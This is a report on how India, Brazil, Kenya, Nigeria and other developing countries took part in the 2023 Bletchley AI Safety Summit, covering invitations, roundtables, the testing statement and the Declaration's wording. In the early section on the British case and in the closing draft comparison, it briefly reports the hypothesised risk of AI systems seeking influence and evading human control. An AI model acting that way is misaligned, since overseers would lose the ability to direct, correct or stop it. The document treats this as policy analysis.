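# Developing countries at the 2023 Bletchley AI Safety Summit: invitations, signatures and ministers' statements

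## The summit and the British government's case about frontier AI

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international conference on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), on 1 and 2 November 2023. It took place at Bletchley Park, the Buckinghamshire estate where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 government leaders and ministers, people from AI companies, academics and members of civil society groups took part. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to a joint statement, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They also backed an international scientific report on the most advanced AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in charge of the writing. South Korea and France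 agreed to host the next summits.

This report covers eight of those countries: India, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia, the Philippines and Chile ("the eight states"). Britain had set the summit's scope and objectives about two months before it took place. This section sets out the British case, including its qualifications, so that readers can judge whether the eight states' ministers agreed with it, objected or changed the subject.

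### What the summit was about

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, called the summit. Michelle Donelan, the secretary of state for science, innovation and technology, opened it, and two representatives of the prime minister, Jonathan Black and Matt Clifford, held the early talks with other governments and with companies. On 4 September 2023 the UK government announced five objectives:

- a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI and of the need to act;
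- a process for continuing international collaboration;
- safety measures for individual organisations to take;
- areas for joint research, including ways to evaluate what models can do;
- a showcase of how safe development would let people use AI for good around the world.

Four of the five concern safety. Only the last is about benefits, and even there safe development comes first.

"Frontier AI" was a fairly new term in 2023. The UK government's published introduction to the meeting, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. The examples at the time were the large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. The definition has no fixed threshold, so a model that counts as frontier AI one year can stop counting the next because better ones have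 appeared. The government also allowed for some "narrow" systems, built for a single task, if they have dangerous abilities.

The host singled out two kinds of risk from frontier AI. Misuse is when a person with bad intentions gets help from a model, for instance in a biological or cyber-attack. Loss of control is when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published for the summit and expressly not a statement of policy, describes two ways loss of control might happen, which can combine. People might hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or better, until taking them back becomes too difficult. Or a system might act to gain influence and evade human control, either because someone instructed it to or because its training left it with goals nobody intended.

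"Catastrophic risk" is the possibility of very large harm from frontier AI, either through deliberate misuse or through systems that escape human control. An example of misuse would be a terrorist group building a biological weapon with a model's help.

"Present harms", by contrast, are the damage AI already does or is about to do, such as deepfakes, fraud, bias, job losses and breaches of privacy. In 2023, criminals were already using AI to imitate the voices of people their victims trusted. The UK government did not deny these harms, but said that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were best left to domestic policy and to international work already under way. It named the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the Council of Europe, the G7's Hiroshima AI Process and the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body on responsible AI. The summit was meant to complement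 those efforts without repeating them.

That division of labour suits Britain better than it suits the eight states, since none of them belongs to the G7 or the Council of Europe and only Chile is a member of the OECD. The most important exception here is the Global Partnership, whose December 2023 meeting India was about to host.

The two sets of risks also overlapped in practice. The discussion paper has a long section on societal harms and treats deliberate disinformation as a form of misuse. In *Secretary of State Michelle Donelan opens the AI Safety Summit*, Donelan listed four themes for the first morning: global safety and security, unpredictable advances, loss of control, and the integration of the technology into society. She added that some of these risks were already harming people.

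### The argument and its premises

Sunak (2023) made the British case most fully in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, which he gave at the Royal Society in London a week before the summit. Much of the evidence for his argument is in the discussion paper.

The government's case begins with the claim that AI's abilities are growing quickly and in ways that are hard to foresee. According to the discussion paper, the computing power used to train AI systems had grown about 55 million times over a decade. Researchers can forecast quite well how accurately a model will guess the next word of a text, given a certain amount of computing power and data, but they cannot forecast which particular skills will come with that accuracy. Developers specify a learning process and then find out what it has produced, and users have often discovered abilities that testing before release had missed. Whether some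 skills really appear suddenly, or only seem to, was in dispute. If abilities are this hard to foresee, a government that waits for a dangerous one to appear before studying it may be too late.

Sunak also warned that AI could cause severe harm. He said it could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, that criminals could use it for cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of it. He quoted a statement, signed by hundreds of AI experts earlier that year, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But he added that the extreme cases were unlikely, that some experts thought they would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over them now. His point was that even a small and uncertain chance of enormous harm is worth a government's attention, especially when the people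 building the technology are among those who warn of it.

The evidence for this premise was mixed in 2023, as the British government's own paper acknowledged. Experts disagreed about how much AI added to the danger of biological attack, and studies had not yet checked whether a model helped more than an ordinary web search. The paper called loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". Many experts thought it very unlikely, and some argued that talking about it drew attention away from present harms. Others considered a permanent and catastrophic loss of control a real possibility. This disagreement does not refute Sunak, whose argument needed only the possibility, but many experts shared the doubts of any minister who questioned the catastrophic scenarios in November 2023.

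Sunak said that "AI does not respect borders", and so Britain could not act alone. The discussion paper gives two more detailed reasons. Companies often develop a system in one country and people use it in another, so the country that suffers a harm may have no authority over the company responsible. Firms that compete to release products quickly may also spend too little on safety, because society at large bears much of the damage when something goes wrong. The paper compares this to carbon emissions and describes a similar collective action problem among countries. For the eight states, this cross-border argument is probably the most important premise, because it explains why a government with no frontier developer on its territory should have a seat at a meeting about frontier AI.

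Sunak drew a fairly modest conclusion from these claims, which was that governments had to agree on what the risks were before they could act together. He proposed an expert panel, inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, to report on the state of the science, but he did not propose an international law. He said Britain would not rush to regulate because governments cannot write sensible laws for something they do not yet fully understand. Meanwhile, governments could learn to test models themselves, so that companies were no longer the only ones checking their own products. He announced a British AI Safety Institute for this purpose, in addition to £100 million already committed to a taskforce.

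Last, the British government tied safety to benefits. It argued that the summit should concentrate on severe risks from frontier AI because people can enjoy what the technology offers only if those risks are managed. Donelan told the delegates that, under the Declaration, addressing the risks was the only way to unlock the opportunities safely. The discussion paper describes the overarching risk as people losing trust in AI, and they and later generations never getting its benefits.

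The British government's premises reasonably support the conclusion that governments should study frontier risks together. They do not establish that these risks deserve priority over present harms or over some countries' lack of access to the technology. To justify making frontier risks the subject of the first summit, the government also needed its claim that other bodies were dealing with the other issues. The idea that safety is the condition for benefits is plausible but incomplete for a poorer country, which would not benefit from even a perfectly safe model if nobody there could afford to run it.

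Before the summit, experts in Britain complained that the government still paid too much attention to speculative catastrophes and too little to harms already happening, according to *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, Computer Weekly's report on the Royal Society speech. By the end of the summit, the prime minister was describing its subject more broadly. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) told delegates that they had looked at everything from bias and misinformation, through misuse, to the most extreme risk of losing control completely. He credited them with the first international statement on the nature of all those risks.

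### Benefits and inclusion in the host's own words

British ministers spoke at length about AI's benefits, and sometimes about poorer countries, so it would be unfair to contrast the eight states' ministers with them as if the British had talked only about catastrophe.

The most generous passage is in *Deputy Prime Minister Oliver Dowden’s speech to the UN General Assembly* (Dowden, 2023), which he gave in New York on 22 September. Dowden called AI a potentially "democratising tool, open to everyone", and compared it to the way digital technology had already spread across the developing world. He said governments should give equal effort to the opportunities and the risks. But he also said the summit would seek a common understanding of the "most extreme risks", with public benefit as a second theme.

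Sunak's Royal Society speech focused more on Britain. He said AI could help end world hunger by making food cheaper and preventing crop failures, and he promised to make the Safety Institute's work available to the world. But the concrete benefits he described were mostly jobs, investment and faster public services for Britain. Donelan warned the delegates that AI could concentrate unaccountable power in a few hands, and asked whether future generations would judge that the summit had done enough to secure their access to AI's benefits.

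In what follows, "access" means a country's ability to obtain and use advanced models, computing power, data and know-how. Sunak's speech gives one example of the cost. Britain was spending almost £1 billion on a supercomputer, which it would open to researchers, businesses and government. Developing one of the most capable models already cost tens of millions of pounds in 2023, and the discussion paper forecast that this would soon rise to hundreds of millions or even billions. Sunak also spoke of Britain's "privileged access" to the leading companies' models, but this was a different kind of access, for safety testing, which he presented as something no other country had.

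"Capacity building" means helping a country acquire its own skills, institutions, computing power and research in AI. For example, the UK government's press release *UK unites with global partners to accelerate development using AI* (2023), issued on the first day of the summit, announced an £80 million collaboration with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others, starting in Africa. One of the UK's aims was to create or expand at least eight AI research laboratories at African universities.

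Neither Sunak nor Donelan used the term "digital public infrastructure", which was prominent in Indian diplomacy that year. It refers to shared digital systems, with or without AI, on which governments and businesses can build services. The G20 (2023), a forum of major economies then under India's presidency, listed the core functions of such infrastructure as digital identity, payments and the sharing of data with consent. The usual example is India's UPI, a system for instant payments between people, businesses and government. *The G20 and India's Digital Public Infrastructure*, from the Institute of South Asian Studies, reports that UPI carried 10.58 billion transactions in August 2023.

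The government initially planned a small meeting of about 100 people. To widen the debate, it held events beforehand with four British national bodies: the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute. Members of the public anywhere in the world could submit questions online.

The UK government gave inclusion more space after the summit. Its Chair's Summary says participants raised the position of developing countries, which may lack the technology to build AI but will still feel its effects. Some called access to data and computing power one of the most critical enablers of AI safety. Participants also wanted present harms tackled with the same energy and urgency as risks at the frontier. The summary attaches no names to these remarks, so it is not evidence of what any of the eight delegations said, but the UK government was willing to publish such views under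 its own name. A minister who raised bias or the digital divide at Bletchley was therefore not contradicting the British government simply by doing so. Any disagreement would lie in what ministers put first and what they thought the summit should lead to.

### "Developing country" and "Global South"

There is no single definition of a developing country. The United Nations conceded in its *Update of the regional groupings for the SDG report and database 2017* (2017) that there was no agreed method for telling developed countries from developing ones. For statistical purposes, it had long classified countries by geography, counting Europe, Northern America, Japan, Australia and New Zealand as developed and everywhere else as developing. By this classification there were as many as 159 developing countries, according to the World Economic Forum (2015). Prospect's *Is it time to retire the term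 developing country* explains that members of the World Trade Organization decide for themselves whether they are developing countries.

The eight states span all four of the World Bank's income groups, which are based on income per head. The Bank's July 2026 list, reproduced by the American accreditation body ACPE in *World Bank Data Country Classifications July 2026* (2026), has Chile in the high-income group, Brazil and Indonesia in the upper-middle group, India, Kenya and Nigeria in the lower-middle group, and Rwanda in the low-income group. The Philippines moved from the lower-middle to the upper-middle group only in that update, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026).

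"Global South" is an even looser political term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, and people disagree about which countries it includes. China, Saudi Arabia and Singapore were also at Bletchley, and all three fall outside the UN's old list of developed regions. But Sunak described China as one of the world's leading AI powers, and Saudi Arabia and Singapore are high-income economies. Chile is also a high-income economy, so the choice of these eight countries is partly a matter of convention.

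## Who was invited, who came and which sessions they joined

### How Britain chose its guests

The British government kept its planned guest list to about 100 so that the discussion would stay focused. Its *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the closest thing to a published rule for choosing those guests: the government would bring together a small number of countries, academics, companies and civil society groups "who have already done thinking in this area". Read literally, this rule selects countries for their earlier work on AI, regardless of population, region or income. The government did not explain what would count as earlier work.

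Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, also blamed the size of the building. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’*, Clifford wrote on X that the limit meant "very tough decisions about invitations". He planned to divide the places among cabinet ministers, heads of AI companies, academics and civil society. Similar shares for the four groups would have given governments about 25 places, close to the 27 foreign governments that eventually confirmed. About 150 people came, exceeding the limit of about 100.

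The government also considered national security when choosing partners and invitees, according to a reply by the minister Paul Scully in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A member of Parliament had asked in October whether the government had invited BGI Group, a Chinese genomics company. Scully did not say whether security considerations had ruled out any country.

The clearest statement of why Britain wanted developing countries at such a small summit came during the event. In The Manila Times' *UK foreign secretary applauds diversity at global AI Summit*, a short AFP video, James Cleverly said that governments had to deal with AI at a global level and that he was "very proud" the meeting had "a number of voices from the developing world". Donelan made a similar point in Washington on 13 November. According to Brookings' *AI Safety Beyond the UK Summit* (2023), when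 asked how Britain would include less-heard voices, she answered that every continent had been represented, and she later mentioned Rwanda.

*The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post Adan wrote before the summit for a British research group that was also on the guest list, describes the trade-off between keeping a group small and including more countries. Small groups agree faster. A few countries host nearly all the leading developers, so an agreement among them might remove most of the risk, and other countries often copy such rules later.

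On the other side, Adan argued that AI's abilities spread as the technology gets cheaper, so one country that fails to stop the publication of a dangerous biological design tool could undo everyone else's work. In Adan's view, governments that take part early are also more likely to stay committed, and those left out may join a rival coalition, perhaps around China. Adan also thought it wrong to exclude most of the world from decisions that would affect it. Adan was an outside researcher, and British ministers may have had other reasons.

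The choice of particular countries is harder to explain. The official criterion fits some of the eight states well. In the UK government's *PH AI Leaders engage in roundtable with UK Ambassador*, the British ambassador in Manila praised the Philippines for being among the first 50 countries with a national AI strategy. Rwanda had adopted a national AI policy in April 2023. But Nigeria and Kenya had no national strategy, as Quenum (2023) pointed out in *Nigeria, Kenya, and Rwanda sign global declaration on AI risks and opportunities*. Condia's *Nigeria, Kenya and Rwanda to ensure AI safety with ‘The Bletchley Declaration’* noted that all three ranked among the ten African governments most ready for AI. The other seven did not attend.

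South Africa's absence is the most puzzling. On 23 October UKTN's *AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) reported that South Africa was expected to attend, alongside Brazil and India. Eight days later South Africa was not on the official list, and TechCentral, a South African news site, reported that it was not among the signatories either. UKTN may have been wrong, Britain may never have invited South Africa, or South Africa may have declined, but no public evidence shows which. Commonwealth membership does not explain the absence, since India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, which attended, are also members.

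One country's absence doesn't show much, though, because most rich European countries were left out too. UKTN also reported that by 7 September Britain had invited only six of the European Union's 27 members, and the same six were on the final list.

### Two lists that almost match

The UK government last updated its list of confirmed attendees on 31 October, the day before the summit opened. The list has 27 governments besides the host. The Declaration has 28 countries, Britain included, and the European Union. The totals agree, but each list has one country that the other lacks:

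| | Attendee list, 31 October 2023 | Declaration, 1 November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | No | Yes |
| New Zealand | Yes | No; joined on 23 October 2024 |

The UK government's press release of 1 November, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), already included Chile, so Chile was not added to the Declaration later. The government headed the Declaration's list "The countries represented were", which suggests that someone attended for Chile. Chile may be missing from the attendee list because it confirmed too late, or because an official already in Britain stood in for a minister.

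New Zealand may have attended without agreeing to the declaration, or it may have dropped out. A year later, its science minister, Judith Collins, announced in the government's *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety* that it had decided to join the declaration.

FCDO Services, a British government agency that helped to run the event, later gave a total of 28 countries and nine international organisations in *Scaling the summit*. If the 28 include Britain, then Chile or New Zealand could have attended, but not both. The October list has only seven multilateral organisations, so it was probably incomplete.

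The invitation list remains private. In November 2023 a member of Parliament asked for the invitation and attendance lists, and the UK government replied by pointing to the published list of organisations. In January 2024 the minister Saqib Bhatti said a more detailed list of attendees would follow once the government had dealt with data protection, but it does not seem to have appeared. The public record therefore does not show which governments declined.

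Bodies from outside government were much less diverse than the governments. The October list has 46 academic and civil society bodies and 40 from industry. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* found that half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States. Rise Networks, of Lagos, was the only one of the 86 based in any of the eight states. The list has no Indian or Brazilian company or university. It does include the National University of Córdoba, from Argentina, which had no government delegation, and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a body of the African Union. China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates each had at least one research institution on the list.

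Some guests from Western institutions knew these regions well. Chinasa Okolo, a Brookings fellow who attended, had written a doctoral thesis on how AI affects people in the Global South, especially in Africa and India. But a government such as Kenya's had to make its case with no university or company from its own country present.

### How many of the 28 were developing countries

Which countries count as developing depends on the definition, and two common definitions give different lists. One is membership of the Group of 77, the largest bloc of developing countries at the United Nations. The group says it has 134 members. The other is the World Bank's classification by income, in which countries below the high-income group are often called low- and middle-income countries.

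By the membership list that the Convention on Biological Diversity reproduces, 12 of the 28 countries in the Declaration belonged to the Group of 77, or 43 per cent. Without China the figure is 11, or 39 per cent. By the income groups in force at the time, in OTHM's *World Bank Group country classifications by income level for FY24*, ten of the 28 were low- or middle-income countries, or 36 per cent. The difference comes from these countries:

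| Country | Group of 77 | World Bank income group, July 2023 to June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Disputed | Upper-middle |
| Türkiye | No | Upper-middle |
| Ukraine | No | Lower-middle |
| Chile | Yes | High |
| Saudi Arabia | Yes | High |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | High |
| Singapore | Yes | High |

China's entry is disputed because, according to Wikipedia's *Group of 77*, the Group counts China as a member but the Chinese government does not consider itself one. China's position at Bletchley also differed from that of every other country in the table. Donelan recalled standing at the podium with the European Union, the United States and China seated beside it, and called getting China to attend and agree one of the summit's big successes.

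Seven of the eight states are developing countries by both measures, and Chile only by the first. Counting only the countries that qualify by both measures, and leaving out China, gives seven, a quarter of the total. Counting every country that qualifies by either measure gives 14, or half. Even the higher counts are small compared with the Group's full membership, since about one member in eleven was at Bletchley.

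Including developing countries was still unusual for meetings on AI governance. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), an academic commentary, called the summit remarkable for including low- and middle-income countries of the Global South. Adan had complained that the main earlier forums mostly excluded such countries. The Global Partnership on AI had 29 members, including India and Brazil but none of the other six.

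The British government emphasised this breadth. Its press release of 1 November named nine countries that had endorsed the Declaration, six of them members of the Group of 77: Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. A week later the government told Parliament that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population. This was true only because they included India, with roughly 1.4 billion people. The other 27 countries together had less than half of the world's population.

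### Who represented the eight states

No official list of delegates is public, so their names have to come from press releases, news reports and photographs. A photograph taken at the summit is stronger evidence that a minister attended than an announcement made two weeks earlier, which shows only that the minister planned to go.

| State | Representative | Rank | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Rajeev Chandrasekhar | Minister of state, below cabinet rank | See the section on India |
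| Indonesia | Nezar Patria | Deputy minister | See the section on Indonesia and the Philippines |
| Philippines | Ivan John Uy, expected | Secretary, a cabinet post | UK government release written before the summit |
| Nigeria | Bosun Tijani | Minister | Speech and photograph in Condia |
| Rwanda | Paula Ingabire | Minister | Photograph in Condia |
| Kenya | Not established | Not established | Country on both lists |
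| Brazil | Not established | Not established | Country on both lists |
| Chile | Not established | Not established | Country in the Declaration only |

The UK government's press release on AI for development that week quoted Eliud Owalo, Kenya's cabinet secretary for information, communications and the digital economy. The quotation does not show that Owalo was at Bletchley, because ministers can supply one from anywhere. The same release quotes Ingabire, Rwanda's minister, but the photograph in Condia is separate evidence that she attended.

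In preparation for the summit, the British embassy in Manila discussed it with officials, businesses and academics at a meeting on 17 October. Jocelle Batapa-Sigue, an undersecretary at the Philippine technology department, thanked Britain for including the country in a "ministerial level discussion". Clifford had said the host wanted cabinet ministers, and at least Nigeria and Rwanda sent ministers who headed their departments.

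### The first day: a plenary and eight roundtables

King Charles sent a video message to the opening plenary. The UK government had planned to follow Donelan's remarks with comments from Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and from "nations at the frontier of AI development", which its programme does not name. Condia quotes from a speech Tijani gave at the summit, so at least one minister from the eight states addressed delegates, but its report does not specify the session.

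Delegates then divided into four roundtables on the risks of frontier AI, and later into four more on what to do about them. If each set of four ran at the same time, as the programme implies, a minister who came without colleagues could have joined only two of the eight.

The UK government published summaries of all eight sessions in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). It discussed the points with each chair beforehand and said they were not British policy.

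| Roundtable | Chair | Points on inequality, the digital divide or capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Misuse | François-Philippe Champagne, Canadian minister | None |
| 2. Unpredictable advances | Yi Zeng, Chinese Academy of Sciences | None |
| 3. Loss of control | Josephine Teo, Singaporean minister | None |
| 4. Integration into society | Marietje Schaake, Stanford | Threat to equality, including in development |
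| 5. What developers should do | Michelle Donelan, British minister | None |
| 6. What national policymakers should do | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI | Capacity across governments; digital divide |
| 7. What the international community should do | Tino Cuéllar, Carnegie Endowment | Sharing benefits so that global inequality narrows |
| 8. What scientists should do | Angela McLean, British chief scientific adviser | Concentrated power; geographical and linguistic inclusion |

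None of the chairs came from the eight states. Teo and Zeng came from countries that the Group of 77 counts as members, but both countries are far more advanced in AI than most of that group.

The concerns of poorer countries appear in half of the summaries, mostly in the second set. Participants in the sixth roundtable wanted governments to build capacity together, perhaps with shared resources and common standards, and to reduce the digital divide through education and skills. The seventh produced three priorities for the next 12 months. Two were about understanding and testing frontier AI, and the third was to form partnerships that spread the benefits of AI in ways that "narrow global inequalities rather than widen them". This is probably the strongest line for the eight states in any of the summaries, because it makes development one of the priorities.

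The fourth roundtable is a little disappointing by comparison. The government had announced global inequality as one of its topics, and the summary even calls society-wide risks an "existential threat" to democracy, human rights and equality. Yet the remedies mostly suit states that already have strong institutions: clarifying existing laws, improving technical tests, using public procurement well and consulting citizens. None is aimed at countries that lack computing power or trained staff.

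The second roundtable's comments on open models are also relevant to access, although the summary does not present them that way. Participants warned that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it proves dangerous, and they called for a discussion of the risks and benefits. Restricting such releases would make AI harder to obtain for countries that cannot afford to train their own models, because downloading a free one is among their cheapest options. Donelan acknowledged this at Brookings, saying that open source "helps to equalize AI".

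Participants in the third roundtable considered whether governments might even have to pause some frontier development to keep enjoying AI's existing benefits while safety research continued. That reason is much weaker for countries that do not yet have those benefits.

The summaries don't name the speakers behind the lines about inequality or language, so those lines can't be credited to delegates from Africa, Asia or Latin America on that basis. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, also described the arguments without names. Some delegates wanted more attention to bias, disinformation and lost jobs. Others talked about technology transfer and whether the public in poorer countries would benefit. Cuéllar wrote that few people denied that these issues mattered, and that the debate was about how to deal with them.

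### The second day: a testing session without the eight

On 2 November, Sunak met what the programme called a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan reconvened the other countries' ministers.

Sunak's group produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement about testing the next generation of models before and after release. It covers ten countries, the European Union and ten companies. The countries are the G7 members (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United States and Britain) plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea. Neither China nor any of the eight states took part.

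All ten companies had their headquarters in the United States, Britain or France, so seven of the ten countries were home to none of them. The statement's reference to governments and "actors developing AI within their countries" therefore does not quite explain who was in the room. Another phrase in the text fits the membership better: governments would work with others that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Indiplomacy reported that Singapore's prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, took part by video at Sunak's invitation, so travel was not a barrier either.

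The statement also covers countries that would use frontier models without developing them. Governments would ensure that someone outside the company evaluated models developed on their territory. They planned to share the results with countries where the models would be deployed, if they could do so safely. Those countries would remain responsible for protecting their own citizens. Participants also said they would look to help developing-country partners build testing capabilities, "as appropriate". The eight states might therefore receive test results and some assistance, but they had no part in settling the terms.

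Several accounts get this wrong. Cuéllar wrote a week later that 28 governments and leading companies had made a joint commitment to test advanced models before release, and that Brazil, India and Indonesia had signed it, but those three countries had not. Cuéllar had chaired a roundtable and sat in the final closed session with Sunak, so even a well-placed participant could confuse the two documents.

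The British government made it easier to confuse the Declaration with the testing agreement. In a statement of 9 November, published by the UK Parliament as *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), it described the Declaration by 28 governments and then said that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed several measures, the first of which was the testing agreement. Further down it referred only to "participating countries". The Declaration mentions safety testing but makes developers mainly responsible for it. The plan for governments to take part in testing particular models came from the smaller group, which used cautious language and mostly wrote of what governments would "plan" to do.

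Meanwhile, the ministers had three roundtables of their own, all with British chairs. The eight states' ministers presumably attended, though again the host published no names. A second UK government document, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), summarises the roundtables.

Oliver Dowden led a discussion of priorities up to 2028, in which ministers stressed investment in skills for the public and for governments. In Donelan's session they discussed disinformation and deepfakes in elections, a pressing matter for India and Indonesia, which were both due to vote in 2024. Participants also said that cooperation had to be inclusive and should draw on existing bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI.

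Cleverly and Donelan chaired the last session, on opportunities. The ministers discussed how AI could be used to reduce poverty, respond to humanitarian crises, support food supply and help meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for 2030. They also discussed translation, health care and protection from floods and fires. This session came closest to the usual concerns of development policy, and it took place the same day the smaller group discussed how to test the models.

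The UK government promised an Expert Advisory Panel for Bengio's scientific report, with representatives from the participating countries, and Donelan's session called on governments to nominate them. This gave the eight states one continuing role in the work on risk. Each could send someone to advise on the evidence about frontier AI systems, although none had joined the agreement on testing these systems.

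## What the Bletchley Declaration says and what agreeing to it meant

The Bletchley Declaration has ten paragraphs of prose, two bullet points and a list of countries. It is the only text from the summit that all eight states certainly agreed to. How much it shows about their views depends on how firm the wording is and whether they helped choose it.

### The ten paragraphs

The table goes through the text the UK government published. The right-hand column lists the clauses a developing country could most easily claim as its own.

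| Paragraph | Main subject | Development, inclusion or existing forums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI's benefits, and the aim of safe, human-centric AI | Inclusive growth, sustainable development |
| 2 | AI in public services, science and climate policy | Sustainable Development Goals, food security |
| 3 | Present harms, including bias and loss of privacy | Existing forums |
| 4 | Frontier risks, including catastrophic harm | None |
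| 5 | International cooperation and regulation | Existing forums, cooperation with more countries |
| 6 | The roles of different actors, and help for developing countries | Digital divide, capacity building, "development gap" |
| 7 | The responsibility of frontier developers | None |
| 8 | An agenda for frontier risk | None |
| 9 | Research on frontier AI safety | Inclusive research network, existing forums |
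| 10 | Future dialogue and a meeting in 2024 | Inclusive dialogue, existing forums |

The declaration's strongest warning is in its fourth paragraph, the only place where the word "catastrophic" appears. The governments agreed that the most significant capabilities of frontier models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of disinformation.

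The wording on loss of control is milder. The fourth paragraph mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that an AI system does what people meant it to do. In the seventh, the governments encourage developers and others to be open about their plans to prevent "issues of control". Neither paragraph describes people becoming unable to stop a system, and the words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in the declaration. Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that several Chinese academics at the summit had signed a statement calling for stricter measures against AI's "existential risk to humanity".

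The declaration's third paragraph deals only with present harms. The governments called fairness, bias, privacy and the other issues listed there "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". In the next paragraph they called it "especially urgent" to understand frontier risks and what to do about them. Britain's ranking of frontier risks above present harms therefore depends largely on the word "especially". A minister who cared most about deepfakes or bias could accept that wording without much difficulty.

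The sixth paragraph comes closest to the usual concerns of poorer countries, and is the only one with the phrase "developing countries". In it, the governments noted the importance of bridging the digital divide, the gap between those with good access to digital technology and those without. They also welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity, support sustainable growth and "address the development gap". The text does not define the development gap, which presumably means differences in income and living standards between countries.

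The passage on help for developing countries is weaker than it looks because the governments only "welcome" such help, which expresses approval without promising any. They used "resolve" for working together on AI in general, intensifying their cooperation on frontier risks, supporting a research network and sustaining a global dialogue. The passage names no donor, sum or date, and the Declaration does not mention technology transfer, digital public infrastructure, or access to models and computing power.

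The declaration uses a firmer verb in its ninth paragraph, where the governments resolve to support an "internationally inclusive" network for research on frontier AI safety. This gives a country like Kenya or Chile some basis for asking to take part, but only in work on Britain's main concern.

The governments mention existing forums and "other relevant initiatives" five times in four paragraphs of the declaration, with small variations in wording, but they do not name any of the forums. A developing country could take the phrase to mean the United Nations, and Britain could equally take it to mean the G7 or the Council of Europe.

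Four of the declaration's ten paragraphs are mainly about frontier AI (4, 7, 8 and 9), three are mainly about benefits or development (1, 2 and 6), and one is mainly about present harms (3). The other two (5 and 10) combine cooperation on AI in general with cooperation on frontier risks. But seven of the ten paragraphs have at least one clause that a developing country could claim, while two mention problems of control and only one mentions catastrophe.

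These counts show that a government could agree to the Declaration without thinking catastrophe was the main problem with AI. They are a poor guide to which subject mattered most, because the document's only agenda, in the eighth paragraph, is "for addressing frontier AI risk", and there is no equivalent for development. The sorting also takes some judgement. A reader who cared more about who joins the research network than about what it studies would count the ninth paragraph under development. It is also impossible to tell from the counts which government asked for which clause.

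### "As appropriate" and "national circumstances"

The governments also left themselves a good deal of discretion. The declaration uses "as appropriate" three times and "where appropriate" twice. It also refers twice to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", once about how countries classify risks and once about how their policies may differ.

In the declaration's fifth paragraph, the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. This commits them to identify and understand the risks but to act only where appropriate, and each government decides for itself when that is. A state that considered loss of control far-fetched could agree to study it and then do nothing. The statements about risk are also cautious. Substantial risks "may" arise, and there is "potential" for catastrophic harm. A government could reject these statements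 only by maintaining that such harm was impossible.

The phrase about national circumstances suited countries at very different stages. The European Union was writing a detailed AI law, and Kenya and Nigeria did not yet have a national AI strategy. All of them could agree to build "respective risk-based policies" because the text set no minimum content or deadline for them. The fifth paragraph also encourages countries to consider "pro-innovation" and proportionate regulation, which would reassure a government worried that safety rules might hold back its industry.

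But the qualifications also protected rich countries. In the sixth paragraph, international collaboration "should endeavour" to involve a broad range of partners "as appropriate". A government can meet that standard by trying and failing to involve a partner, or by deciding that the partner is not appropriate. A smaller group therefore did not breach the Declaration when it met the next day to agree on safety testing without any of the eight states.

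### A text finished before the summit

A Bloomberg report, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023), described a draft of the declaration dated 16 October that had gone to the countries and others attending. Officials hoped to finish the wording by 25 October, and they seem to have met that date. An entry in the Austrian Parliament's register of EU papers, *Commission's intention to coordinate the Member States’ positions* (2023), is titled "Final version of the communiqué" and dated 25 October. The Spanish news agency EFE also reported, on the day the declaration was published, that governments had agreed it before the summit.

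So there were about nine days between the draft that Bloomberg saw and the final version. Comparing Bloomberg's quotations with the published text shows some of what changed:

| Draft of 16 October | Published text |
|---|---|
| Harm from the "most dangerous capabilities" | Harm from the "most significant capabilities" |
| The "most significant" risks arise from misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise" from them |
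| AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| AI "must" be human-centric, safe, trustworthy and responsible | AI "should" be so |
| "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

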